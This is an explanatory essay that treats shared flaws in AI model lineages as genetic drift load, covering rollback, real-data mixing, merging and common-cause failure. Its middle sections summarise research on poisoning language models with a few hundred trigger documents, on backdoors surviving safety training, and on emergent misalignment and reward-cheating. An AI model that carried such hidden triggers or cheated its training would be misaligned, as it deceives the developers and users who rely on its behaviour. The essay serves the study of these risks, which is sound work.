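This advantage depends on a flaw causing small incidents before a large one. Breeders had some warning of the blight but did not act on it in time. If attackers can exploit a software flaw in every system on the same day, there may be no warning.

The developer's repair also has to work. Waymo's cars entered construction zones again even though the company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May 2026 and California had already restricted its operations once.

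## Can a flaw be removed once every system has it?

A developer that controls every copy of a model can sometimes remove a known flaw with one update, which is impossible in an animal population. Removal is much harder if nobody has noticed the flaw, if it comes from data that other models share, or if outsiders have copies of the weights. Immigration, genetic rescue and recombination all have counterparts in AI, but none reliably removes a flaw that every source has.

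### Rollback and recall

When drift fixes a harmful allele in an isolated population, the better allele no longer exists there. A developer usually still has the earlier version of a model, because a checkpoint is only a file. Biology has partial equivalents, such as seed banks and frozen bacteria that researchers can revive, but these cannot quickly replace a whole population.

Stored versions also help a developer find when a flaw first appeared. Suppose a developer has kept 16 successive versions, the latest has a flaw, and the flaw never went away once it appeared. Testing a version in the middle shows which half contains the first flawed one, and repeating this on the remaining half identifies it in four tests. The developer can then go back to the version before it, losing any later improvements, or resume training from there with different data.

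A company can recall its whole fleet to repair a shared flaw, as Waymo did in November 2026. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One of the two flaws did not yet have a fix. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways.

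An update may also fail to solve the problem. Waymo issued an earlier recall in December 2025 because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it while its red lights were flashing. The company said it had finished updating the software in all affected cars the previous month. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that US regulators have since opened an investigation and that most of the incidents happened after the update. The investigators have not yet decided whether the update was inadequate, but if it was, every affected car received the same inadequate repair.

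Rollback is least useful against the flaws that make up drift load. These flaws barely affect test scores or sales, so a developer has little reason to look for them and may not know there is anything to undo.

Going back to an old checkpoint also fails if the cause is in the training data. The checkpoint may be free of the flaw, but a new model trained on the same data can acquire it again. OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged its models to mention goblins, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

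The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the copies people already have or make those people install the new one. Anyone who has fine-tuned the flawed version would have to repeat that work on the corrected one. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, so correcting the original would leave up to 146 other models to repair or replace.

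### Fresh real data as immigration

In a small population, immigrants can bring back alleles that drift has eliminated. Gilestro compares them to verified real examples that a developer adds to the training data in each generation. Suppose each model learns from n samples of the previous model's output and m real samples, and copies their frequencies exactly. Diversity settles at the level where the real samples restore variety as fast as drift removes it. If m is much smaller than n, that level, as a fraction of the diversity of the real data, is about

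2m / (2m + 1)

One real sample per generation therefore keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. The result does not depend on n. The reason becomes clear if we trace two of a model's answers back through the generations:

1. In each generation, the chance that both answers come from the same sample of the previous model's output is about 1/n. If they do, they are identical.
2. The chance that at least one of them comes from a real sample is about 2m/n. If it does, the two answers differ as often as two real examples would.
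3. Tracing back to a real sample is therefore 2m times as likely as tracing back to a shared one, so it happens first with probability 2m/(2m + 1).

A larger n makes both events rarer in the same proportion, so the number of real samples matters, not their share of the data. Conservation biologists have long used a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation, whatever the population size.

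A particular rare item can disappear even when overall diversity is high. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). The table assumes that there is still much more model output than real data.

| Real samples per generation | Diversity kept | Chance of including an item with a frequency of 1 in 100 | Chance of including an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 |
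|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | almost certain | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | almost certain | 63% |

Gilestro concludes that a developer needs at least about 1/p real samples per generation to protect an item with frequency p. That many samples give only a 63% chance of including the item each time, and the next model may still lose it if just one copy is included. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3/p samples, or 30,000 for an item with a frequency of one in 10,000. With ten real samples per generation, such an item would appear only once in 1,000 generations on average. If it were the correct dose of a rarely used drug, the models could lack it almost all the time while keeping 95% of their diversity.

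A developer who knows what is at risk can make better use of a small number of real samples. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same number of real samples. When all of them came from one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the samples covered every topic.

Real networks may need more real data than the simulation did, because they do not copy frequencies exactly. In the simulation, where each model learned from 200 samples, 5% real data kept 95% of the diversity. Gilestro's image generator, which had collapsed when it trained only on its own drawings, needed more because it sharpened its data. It kept all 30 kinds of digit with about 10% real data.

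The formula gives the level that diversity eventually reaches, but the share of real data determines how fast it gets there. Suppose every model output has a neutral flaw that the real data lack. With ten real samples and 200 model outputs, the flaw's expected frequency halves in about 14 generations. With ten real samples and a million model outputs, that takes about 69,000 generations. Adding a little real data to a large training set is therefore a good way to prevent drift, but it removes an already universal flaw very slowly.

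Real data also have to come from outside the collapsed lineage. In Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered the items it had lost. Developers who keep their original data avoid this problem.

### Can a few harmful documents spread a flaw in the same way?

A small number of examples can also introduce a flaw. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to do this from 250 documents, but 100 were too few.

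The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data and 0.00016% of the largest models', so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

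Gilestro considers this the same rule as the one for real data, because in both cases the number of copies matters and the amount of other data does not. But the experiment does not test the drift formula, because each model was trained only once and drift acts over generations. The 1/p rule concerns whether an item reaches the training data by chance, and here the researchers put the documents there. In the runs that failed, all 100 documents were in the training data, but the model had not learned enough from them.

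There is also a simpler explanation for why clean data mattered so little. Gibberish followed the trigger phrase in every harmful document, and ordinary text, however much was added, gave the model practically no examples of anything else following it. A model that copied frequencies exactly would have learned the behaviour from a single document, so the need for more than 100 must come from the way real networks learn.

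Extra clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it continue sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a student model on 5,000 of these sequences, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary sequences written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not. Training on only the original 5,000 for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

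Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean sequences helped the student link the German signal to the name Michael. In the first dataset, number sequences and the name always occurred together, so the student could link the signal to either. The clean data contained number sequences without the signal, which left only the name. The student still needed about 500 planted examples, even with 100,000 clean ones.

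The researchers describe this with a simple statistical model. If there are k planted examples and a very large number of similar clean ones, the strength of the learned behaviour approaches

1 / (1 + c/k)

where c is a constant that measures how reluctant the student is to link the behaviour to the name. Gilestro's formula, 2m/(2m + 1), equals 1/(1 + 1/(2m)), so the two have the same shape. Yet Clarke and colleagues' model has no generations and no drift. An effect that depends on the number of examples and not on their share is therefore weak evidence that drift is responsible.

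The share of bad data does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted fraction, and the exponent depended on model size and training length. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, whom Gilestro cites, likewise found that the best mixture for one kind of regression is about 60% real data, because every example affects the average error.

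A 2025 result by Kazdan and colleagues, which Gilestro also cites, gives the drift formula better support. They found that the number of real samples in the training data predicted model collapse better than the proportion of real samples did. They repeatedly trained models on model output, the situation the formula describes.

### Genetic rescue and extra model lines

Conservationists sometimes bring animals from another population into a declining one, a method called genetic rescue. Stewart and colleagues tested it on flour beetles. They started populations with 10 or 40 beetles and moved them from wheat flour to corn flour. As a control, they replaced the beetles in some populations every generation with others from a large stock, which prevented adaptation and minimized drift.

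In the better of two corn-flour environments, the evolving populations soon outgrew the controls, but their advantage had disappeared by about the seventh generation. After eight generations, the researchers mixed beetles from different evolving populations, and growth recovered. The gain from mixing was about as large as the benefit of adaptation, which suggests that drift load had offset almost all of that benefit. Mixing probably worked because the populations had fixed different harmful alleles, so it would not have helped with an allele that they had all fixed.

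The nearest equivalent in AI is to maintain several model lines that learn from one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with two small language models, OPT-125m and GPT-2:

1. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same pretrained model, and trained each copy on its own part.
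2. Each copy generated as much new text as it had received.
3. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the new text, divided it equally among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

The single model was best at first because it had all the data. The 16 models each had only a sixteenth of the data and began much worse. But the single model deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. The single model had the best average only over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2.

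The best number of models increased with the number of rounds and with model size. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round improved the results, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models.

Drift does not explain this benefit. If the models had copied frequencies exactly, splitting the data would have made almost no difference, because the pool contained the same number of samples each round regardless of the number of models. But the models generated text with beam search, which makes likely text even more common. Hodel and West suggest that text from models with different training data is more useful for training than text from a single model. They also think that training on less data limits the damage once the data have become poor. Their follow-up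 tests found no single factor that explained the whole difference.

The experiment also does not show that extra lines can remove a universal flaw. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether they had different faults. All the copies came from one pretrained model, so every line would have started with any flaws that model had. A line from another developer might lack the flaw, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

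### Merging as recombination

Merging models can combine their strengths, much as sexual reproduction can bring together good alleles from two parents. Gilestro trained three versions of a small model on different kinds of task and averaged the changes that training had made to their weights. A merged model made with a method that reduces conflicts between those changes scored 0.65 over all the tasks, compared with 0.59 for the best of the three.

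Averaging also dilutes any weight change that only one parent has. With four parents, a simple average keeps a quarter of that change. This could weaken a flaw, but it could also weaken a skill. On harder tasks, Gilestro's merged model did no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one worked better, with a score of 0.50 against 0.41.

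Gilestro then followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill, such as answering science questions, and trained on examples of its earlier skills. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. The table shows the best lineage's final accuracy, averaged over three runs, under different merging rules.

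| Rule | Accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Forced merging did about as well as no merging for three generations, but then its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging only when it helped gave an early lead but no lasting advantage, since every lineage eventually learned all six skills anyway.

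Gilestro attributes much of the damage from each merge to conflicting conventions, such as one parent answering "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". The merged model cannot follow both conventions in the same answer, so it must be wrong by at least one parent's standard. A stored ancestor is safer to merge with because it shares the lineage's conventions and lacks only what the lineage has learned since.

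Separate experiments support this explanation. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers to give different labels to the same images. As the share of classes with conflicting labels rose, the merged classifier's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Classifiers that learned different things without conflict still merged well, even after 6.4 times the original amount of training.

However, conflicts do not explain when the six-generation populations collapsed. When Gilestro moved the two skills with conflicting conventions to the last two generations, forced merging still began to fail in the fourth, before those skills were introduced. Some other effect must have built up over the generations, possibly from the amount of training or the number of skills in each model. These increased together, so their effects could not be separated.

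None of these experiments tried to remove a harmful behaviour, but they suggest a limit to what merging can fix. In 39 pairs of models, merging tended to do more damage when the parents had given different answers to the same questions beforehand. Two models with the same flaw give the same wrong answer, so they may merge without difficulty and produce a model that still has the flaw.

### Which flaws survive later training?

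After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make it helpful and safe. This can remove a flaw without a rollback. In some cases of emergent misalignment, a few dozen steps of good training removed most of the visible misconduct. Other flaws last longer. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the harmful examples into the original data.

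They did not test whether such behaviours survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a tendency to produce gibberish after a trigger survived two common kinds of later training, but they used relatively small models and did not give the larger ones the usual amount of pretraining data. Hubinger and colleagues found that year that planted behaviours were more likely to persist in larger models. They added the behaviours after pretraining, so their result may not apply to flaws acquired earlier.

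The clearest pattern in the more recent evidence is that flaws survive in situations that later training does not cover. Dubiński and colleagues found this in misaligned models with three remedies: mixing in good data, further training on helpful conversations, and inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues note the result for inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting adds to the bad training examples an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The model is meant to link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues applied this to examples of a model cheating on simple tasks. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it received the instruction again, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples involved cheating and the rest were good answers to similar tasks,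 the figure rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, it was 4.5%.

These are the highest rates each run reached during training, and the model was small. Still, the experiment shows that good examples can confine a flaw to certain situations without removing it, and can even make it stronger there. The kind of good example also matters. When the researchers used mathematics problems instead of similar tasks, the rate under the special instruction was 6.0%, about the same as with the cheating examples alone.

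Later training selects only against behaviour that appears during that training. A flaw that appears only after an unusual cue is hidden from selection, much as a rare recessive allele is until inbreeding exposes it. Testers can expose such a flaw with prompts that resemble the data a model learned from, but they need to know what those data looked like. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where examples came from, such as unusual templates, before mixing datasets, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

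## Where does the comparison with genetics fail?

The comparison fails mainly because flaws arise differently in AI systems than in living things, and affect the population differently. Training changes a model in a chosen direction, a model's behaviours share the same weights, a flawed model is as easy to copy as a good one, and developers decide what counts as success. Simpler explanations account for most known shared flaws at least as well as drift does, though the mathematics of drift gives a few correct numbers that those explanations do not.

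### Variation is not blind

Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, whereas each step of training uses gradient descent to make the small change to the model's weights that would most reduce its error, known as the loss. Developers also choose their data and methods for a purpose. Drift load requires a bias towards harmful changes. It is reasonable to expect that bias in mutations, because random changes to a working system usually damage it, but this reasoning doesn't apply to changes designed to reduce the loss. In AI, researchers would therefore have to measure the bias instead of assuming it.

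One reply is that blind and directed variation can have the same effect. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) that a network trained by selecting among very small random mutations follows gradient descent with random noise added. The comparison then depends on how much of the change is noise.

For one training method, nearly all of it is. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add random noise to the weights of each, score the copies, and shift the original towards the noise in the copies that scored well. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared this with GRPO, a mainstream method that uses gradients. They predicted that changes with no effect on the score would build up like a random walk, so that the square of the distance the weights travel is about

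α²Td / N

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies. With a step size of 0.00075, four billion weights and 30 copies, the distance should be about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87 and 173. More copies mean less drift, as in a larger population. GRPO reached similar accuracy with a distance of less than 2, and its path did not follow the formula.

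It is less clear whether this drift does any damage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model lost earlier skills. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, a general-knowledge score fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, but an instruction-following score rose by 2.2 points. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that models generally kept their other abilities, even though their weights moved more than 40 times as far as under GRPO. They could also undo most of the smaller weight changes with little effect on the task. They attribute the losses in the earlier study to overfitting, or learning a small training set too closely. If they are right, weights can drift a long way without creating a load.

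A better reply to the objection is that deliberate changes have unplanned side effects, though these are not necessarily random. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how training a model to take one narrow stance can give it a broad ideology that nobody chose. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment in 12 open models, using several random seeds. The broad misconduct appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task. Chance would not produce such regular timing. Developers could often avoid the misconduct by stopping training earlier. With medical training data, stopping early prevented a general spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

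### Behaviours have no separate loci

The usual calculation of drift load gives each harmful variant its own locus and its own reduction in fitness. But a neural network represents more features than it can keep separate, an overlap that researchers call superposition. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a finding that fine-tuning one feature also strengthens others that overlap with it.

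*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the results of narrow fine-tuning as coherent, persistent shifts in behaviour rather than scattered errors. The kind of shift depends on the data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Until they know why, nobody can list a model's flaws and multiply their harmful effects as if each flaw had arisen separately.

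The calculation simplifies biology too. Genes interact, and bacteria pass on their whole genome as one block, yet drift can still fix harmful mutations in bacteria. The more serious difference is that an offspring either inherits an allele or doesn't, whereas a behaviour can be diluted. Suppose one model insults users in 8% of its replies and another never does. A model trained on an equal mixture of their replies would insult users in about 4% of its own.

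Gilestro compares training on the averaged outputs of several parent models to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare useful variant at every cross until it vanished. Mendel's separate units of inheritance answered this objection, but it applies again when models train on averaged outputs. In Gilestro's model, averaging more parents makes a rare item more likely to be in the mixture but proportionally less frequent there, so its expected share in the child stays the same. A whole fleet could therefore share a weak tendency that is neither fixed nor absent. Biologists have a theory for graded traits such as height, but it also assumes that many separate loci underlie them.

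### A flawed model does not leave fewer copies

Mutational meltdown has a feedback loop because harmful mutations reduce the number of offspring. A developer can make a million copies of a flawed model as easily as of a good one, so the flaw does not by itself reduce the number of copies.

If a flaw drove customers away, the developer would have less revenue to spend on testing and might accept more flaws in the next model, which could drive away more customers. The developer would also have less to spend on experiments and so would make fewer improvements, which is closer to the mutational drought that Mawass and colleagues describe.

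This loop is hypothetical, and two things work against it. First, customers who leave one developer can usually go to another, so the better lineage grows while the flawed one shrinks, which is ordinary selection. If every lineage has the flaw, customers have no better model to move to. Second, the flaws that matter for drift load barely affect a model's prospects, so they would drive few customers away. An obvious flaw might well bankrupt a developer, but tests should catch that kind of flaw.

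### The developer writes the fitness criterion

A developer chooses the tests that define fitness for an AI system and can change them with every release, whereas nobody decides what counts as fitness for a wild animal. This difference alone doesn't defeat the comparison, because animal breeders also choose what to select for, and population genetics describes their herds well. But it does make prediction harder. Adding a question to a test can suddenly change a flaw's selection coefficient, so a value measured for one release may be useless for the next.

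Gilestro simulated what happens when the selection criterion no longer depends on the truth. A population of 60 agents, each with 12 loci, evolved for 80 generations. An agent's score was a weighted average of its true fitness and its agreement with the other agents. When the score depended only on agreement, the population settled on a confident but wrong consensus. When the score included true fitness, and with recombination and a rule that preserved diversity, the population came close to the best possible solution. Gilestro acknowledges that the agreement-only version "fails by construction", because agents rewarded for agreeing will agree. The simulation therefore illustrates the danger but is not evidence that it occurs in real models.

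Developers sometimes train real models on agreement, by having a model answer the same question many times and rewarding the answers that match the majority. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, on any single question considered separately, this reinforces whichever answer the model already favours. Training pushes a model that is right more than half the time towards always being right, and one that is right less than half the time towards always being wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

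Yet this training often works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an experiment in which the training raised a model's majority-vote accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. They say it works because questions share weights. When a model trains on a large batch of questions, the reward for any one question causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but training on the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. Shared weights can therefore protect a model from mistakes that would have become fixed if each question were a separate locus.

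The protection works only if the mistakes are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels marking answers as right or wrong did not change the direction of training. Reversing the same proportion by a common rule did change it. The rule penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. A population scored on agreement is therefore in much more danger when its members share a misconception than when their mistakes are unrelated.

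### Language models that really do mutate

Mutation and inheritance are literal in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the November 2026 study by Arend Hintze. The genome in its main experiments is a short program that trains a small new model to recite the program's text. The recited text, including any errors, becomes the next generation's genome, and those errors are the mutations.

The first genome was 1,791 characters long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was lethal. One error changed the name of the file where the new model should have been saved, so the next step could not find it. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. An error that turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

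Parts of the genome that did not affect survival drifted. One lineage carried 100 facts in its comments. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of them, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Another lineage carried the controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Selection acted on the controller, which was perfect after 107 steps.

Populations did badly in the same game when the weights themselves were the genome. Random changes to the weights altered both the controller and the copying program, and most changes that had any effect broke the copying. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out in what Hintze calls a mutational meltdown. Each population could hold 100 members, but only those that could still copy themselves became parents, so each failure to copy reduced the number of parents.

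A flaw in a commercial model does not affect its ability to reproduce, because the developer's software copies the model and errors in the model's answers cannot damage that software. Unlike fine-tuned behaviours, the successful controller also had its own line in the genome, which could mutate without disturbing the rest.

The criterion for choosing parents could also drive a population extinct. In one experiment, Hintze picked parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places in generation 17, and the population went extinct in generation 18.

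### Three simpler explanations

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several supposedly independent systems. In a well-known software example from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program without communicating, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. The programmers shared a specification, and some parts of the task were hard for everyone.

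*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The models' common training data may have contributed, but the human result shows that programs can fail together without any common lineage. Variety still helped, since single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times.

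The shared cause can also lie outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models from different developers can fail together if they all consult the same corrupted search index. Counting joint failures does not identify their cause, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds a manual search for common faults.

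Shared flaws could also come from biased optimisation, in which training pushes every model the same way, or from gaps in testing, which let flaws through. The table compares the predictions of these two explanations with those of drift load for the case where researchers repeat the training from the same starting model and collect new data each time.

| | Repeated runs | Larger samples or tests | Cost of the flaw | Added real data |
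|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift load | Different runs end with different flaws | Fewer and milder flaws | Only flaws that barely affect selection spread | A few examples per generation preserve most variety |
| Common-cause failure | All runs fail on the same inputs | No improvement | Mild or severe | Help only if they correct the shared cause |
| Biased optimisation | All runs move the same way | Less noise but the same bias | Can be severe if the reward favours the flaw | Help only if they offset the bias |
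| Gap in testing | Runs may differ, but all pass the test | No improvement without wider coverage | Any cost that the test does not measure | Help if they cover the missing situation |

Sample size is the clearest way to tell drift from bias. In Riis's equations, the random changes disappear as the amount of text approaches infinity. Wilson and colleagues show that errors in a common direction leave a minimum level of distortion, however large the batch. If a developer trains on ten times as much data from the same source and still gets the same flaw, they therefore have good reason to suspect bias.

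A flaw's mildness is weaker evidence of drift in AI systems than in genetics, because mild flaws in AI systems can survive without drift. Dalla Riva shows that pressure towards simpler models removes the distinctions that help least with the training tasks. If almost no training text depends on the difference between two similar drugs, a model may treat them as one, and so may every other model trained on that text. A model can be as good as possible at its training tasks and still fail in use if users need distinctions that the training data never required.

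A gap in testing only partly competes with drift load as an explanation for shared flaws, because drift load also requires tests that miss some flaws. The gap explains why a flaw survives but not where it came from. If repeated runs produce different flaws and the test misses them all, drift may explain which flaw each run ends up with, but it isn't needed if every run produces the same one.

### Where the mathematics of drift adds a correct number

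The loss of rare content is the best example. Benati and colleagues' formula predicts how long a chain of models will take to lose its first item, which none of the three rivals does, and its predictions matched the waiting times in their small neural network.

The formula for real data matched Gilestro's simulations to within 0.5%, but it is less exact for trained networks. The image generator needed more real data than the simulation did. Hoy and colleagues' formula for wandering weights is accurate to within about 4% for the two models they tested, but only under a training method that uses random mutation.

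These successes do not show that the process is specifically genetic. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) notes that the Wright-Fisher model also describes how dialects change, and that it approximates models in which voters copy one another's opinions. The model applies whenever individuals copy a variant with a probability equal to its frequency. Hoy and colleagues' formula describes an ordinary random walk, which is familiar to physicists and does not depend on genetics.

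The numbers also measure lost variety and distance travelled, not harm. To test drift load itself, researchers could start 1,000 chains of models, each with a bad habit in 10% of answers, train each new model on 200 answers from the last, and make answers with the habit 0.5% less likely to enter the training set. If the models copied frequencies exactly, Kimura's formula implies that the habit would take over in about 35 chains, compared with 100 if answers with the habit were as likely to be chosen as the others. With 2,000 answers per generation, it should not take over in any. A strong shared bias towards the habit would make it take over in nearly all the chains at both sample sizes.
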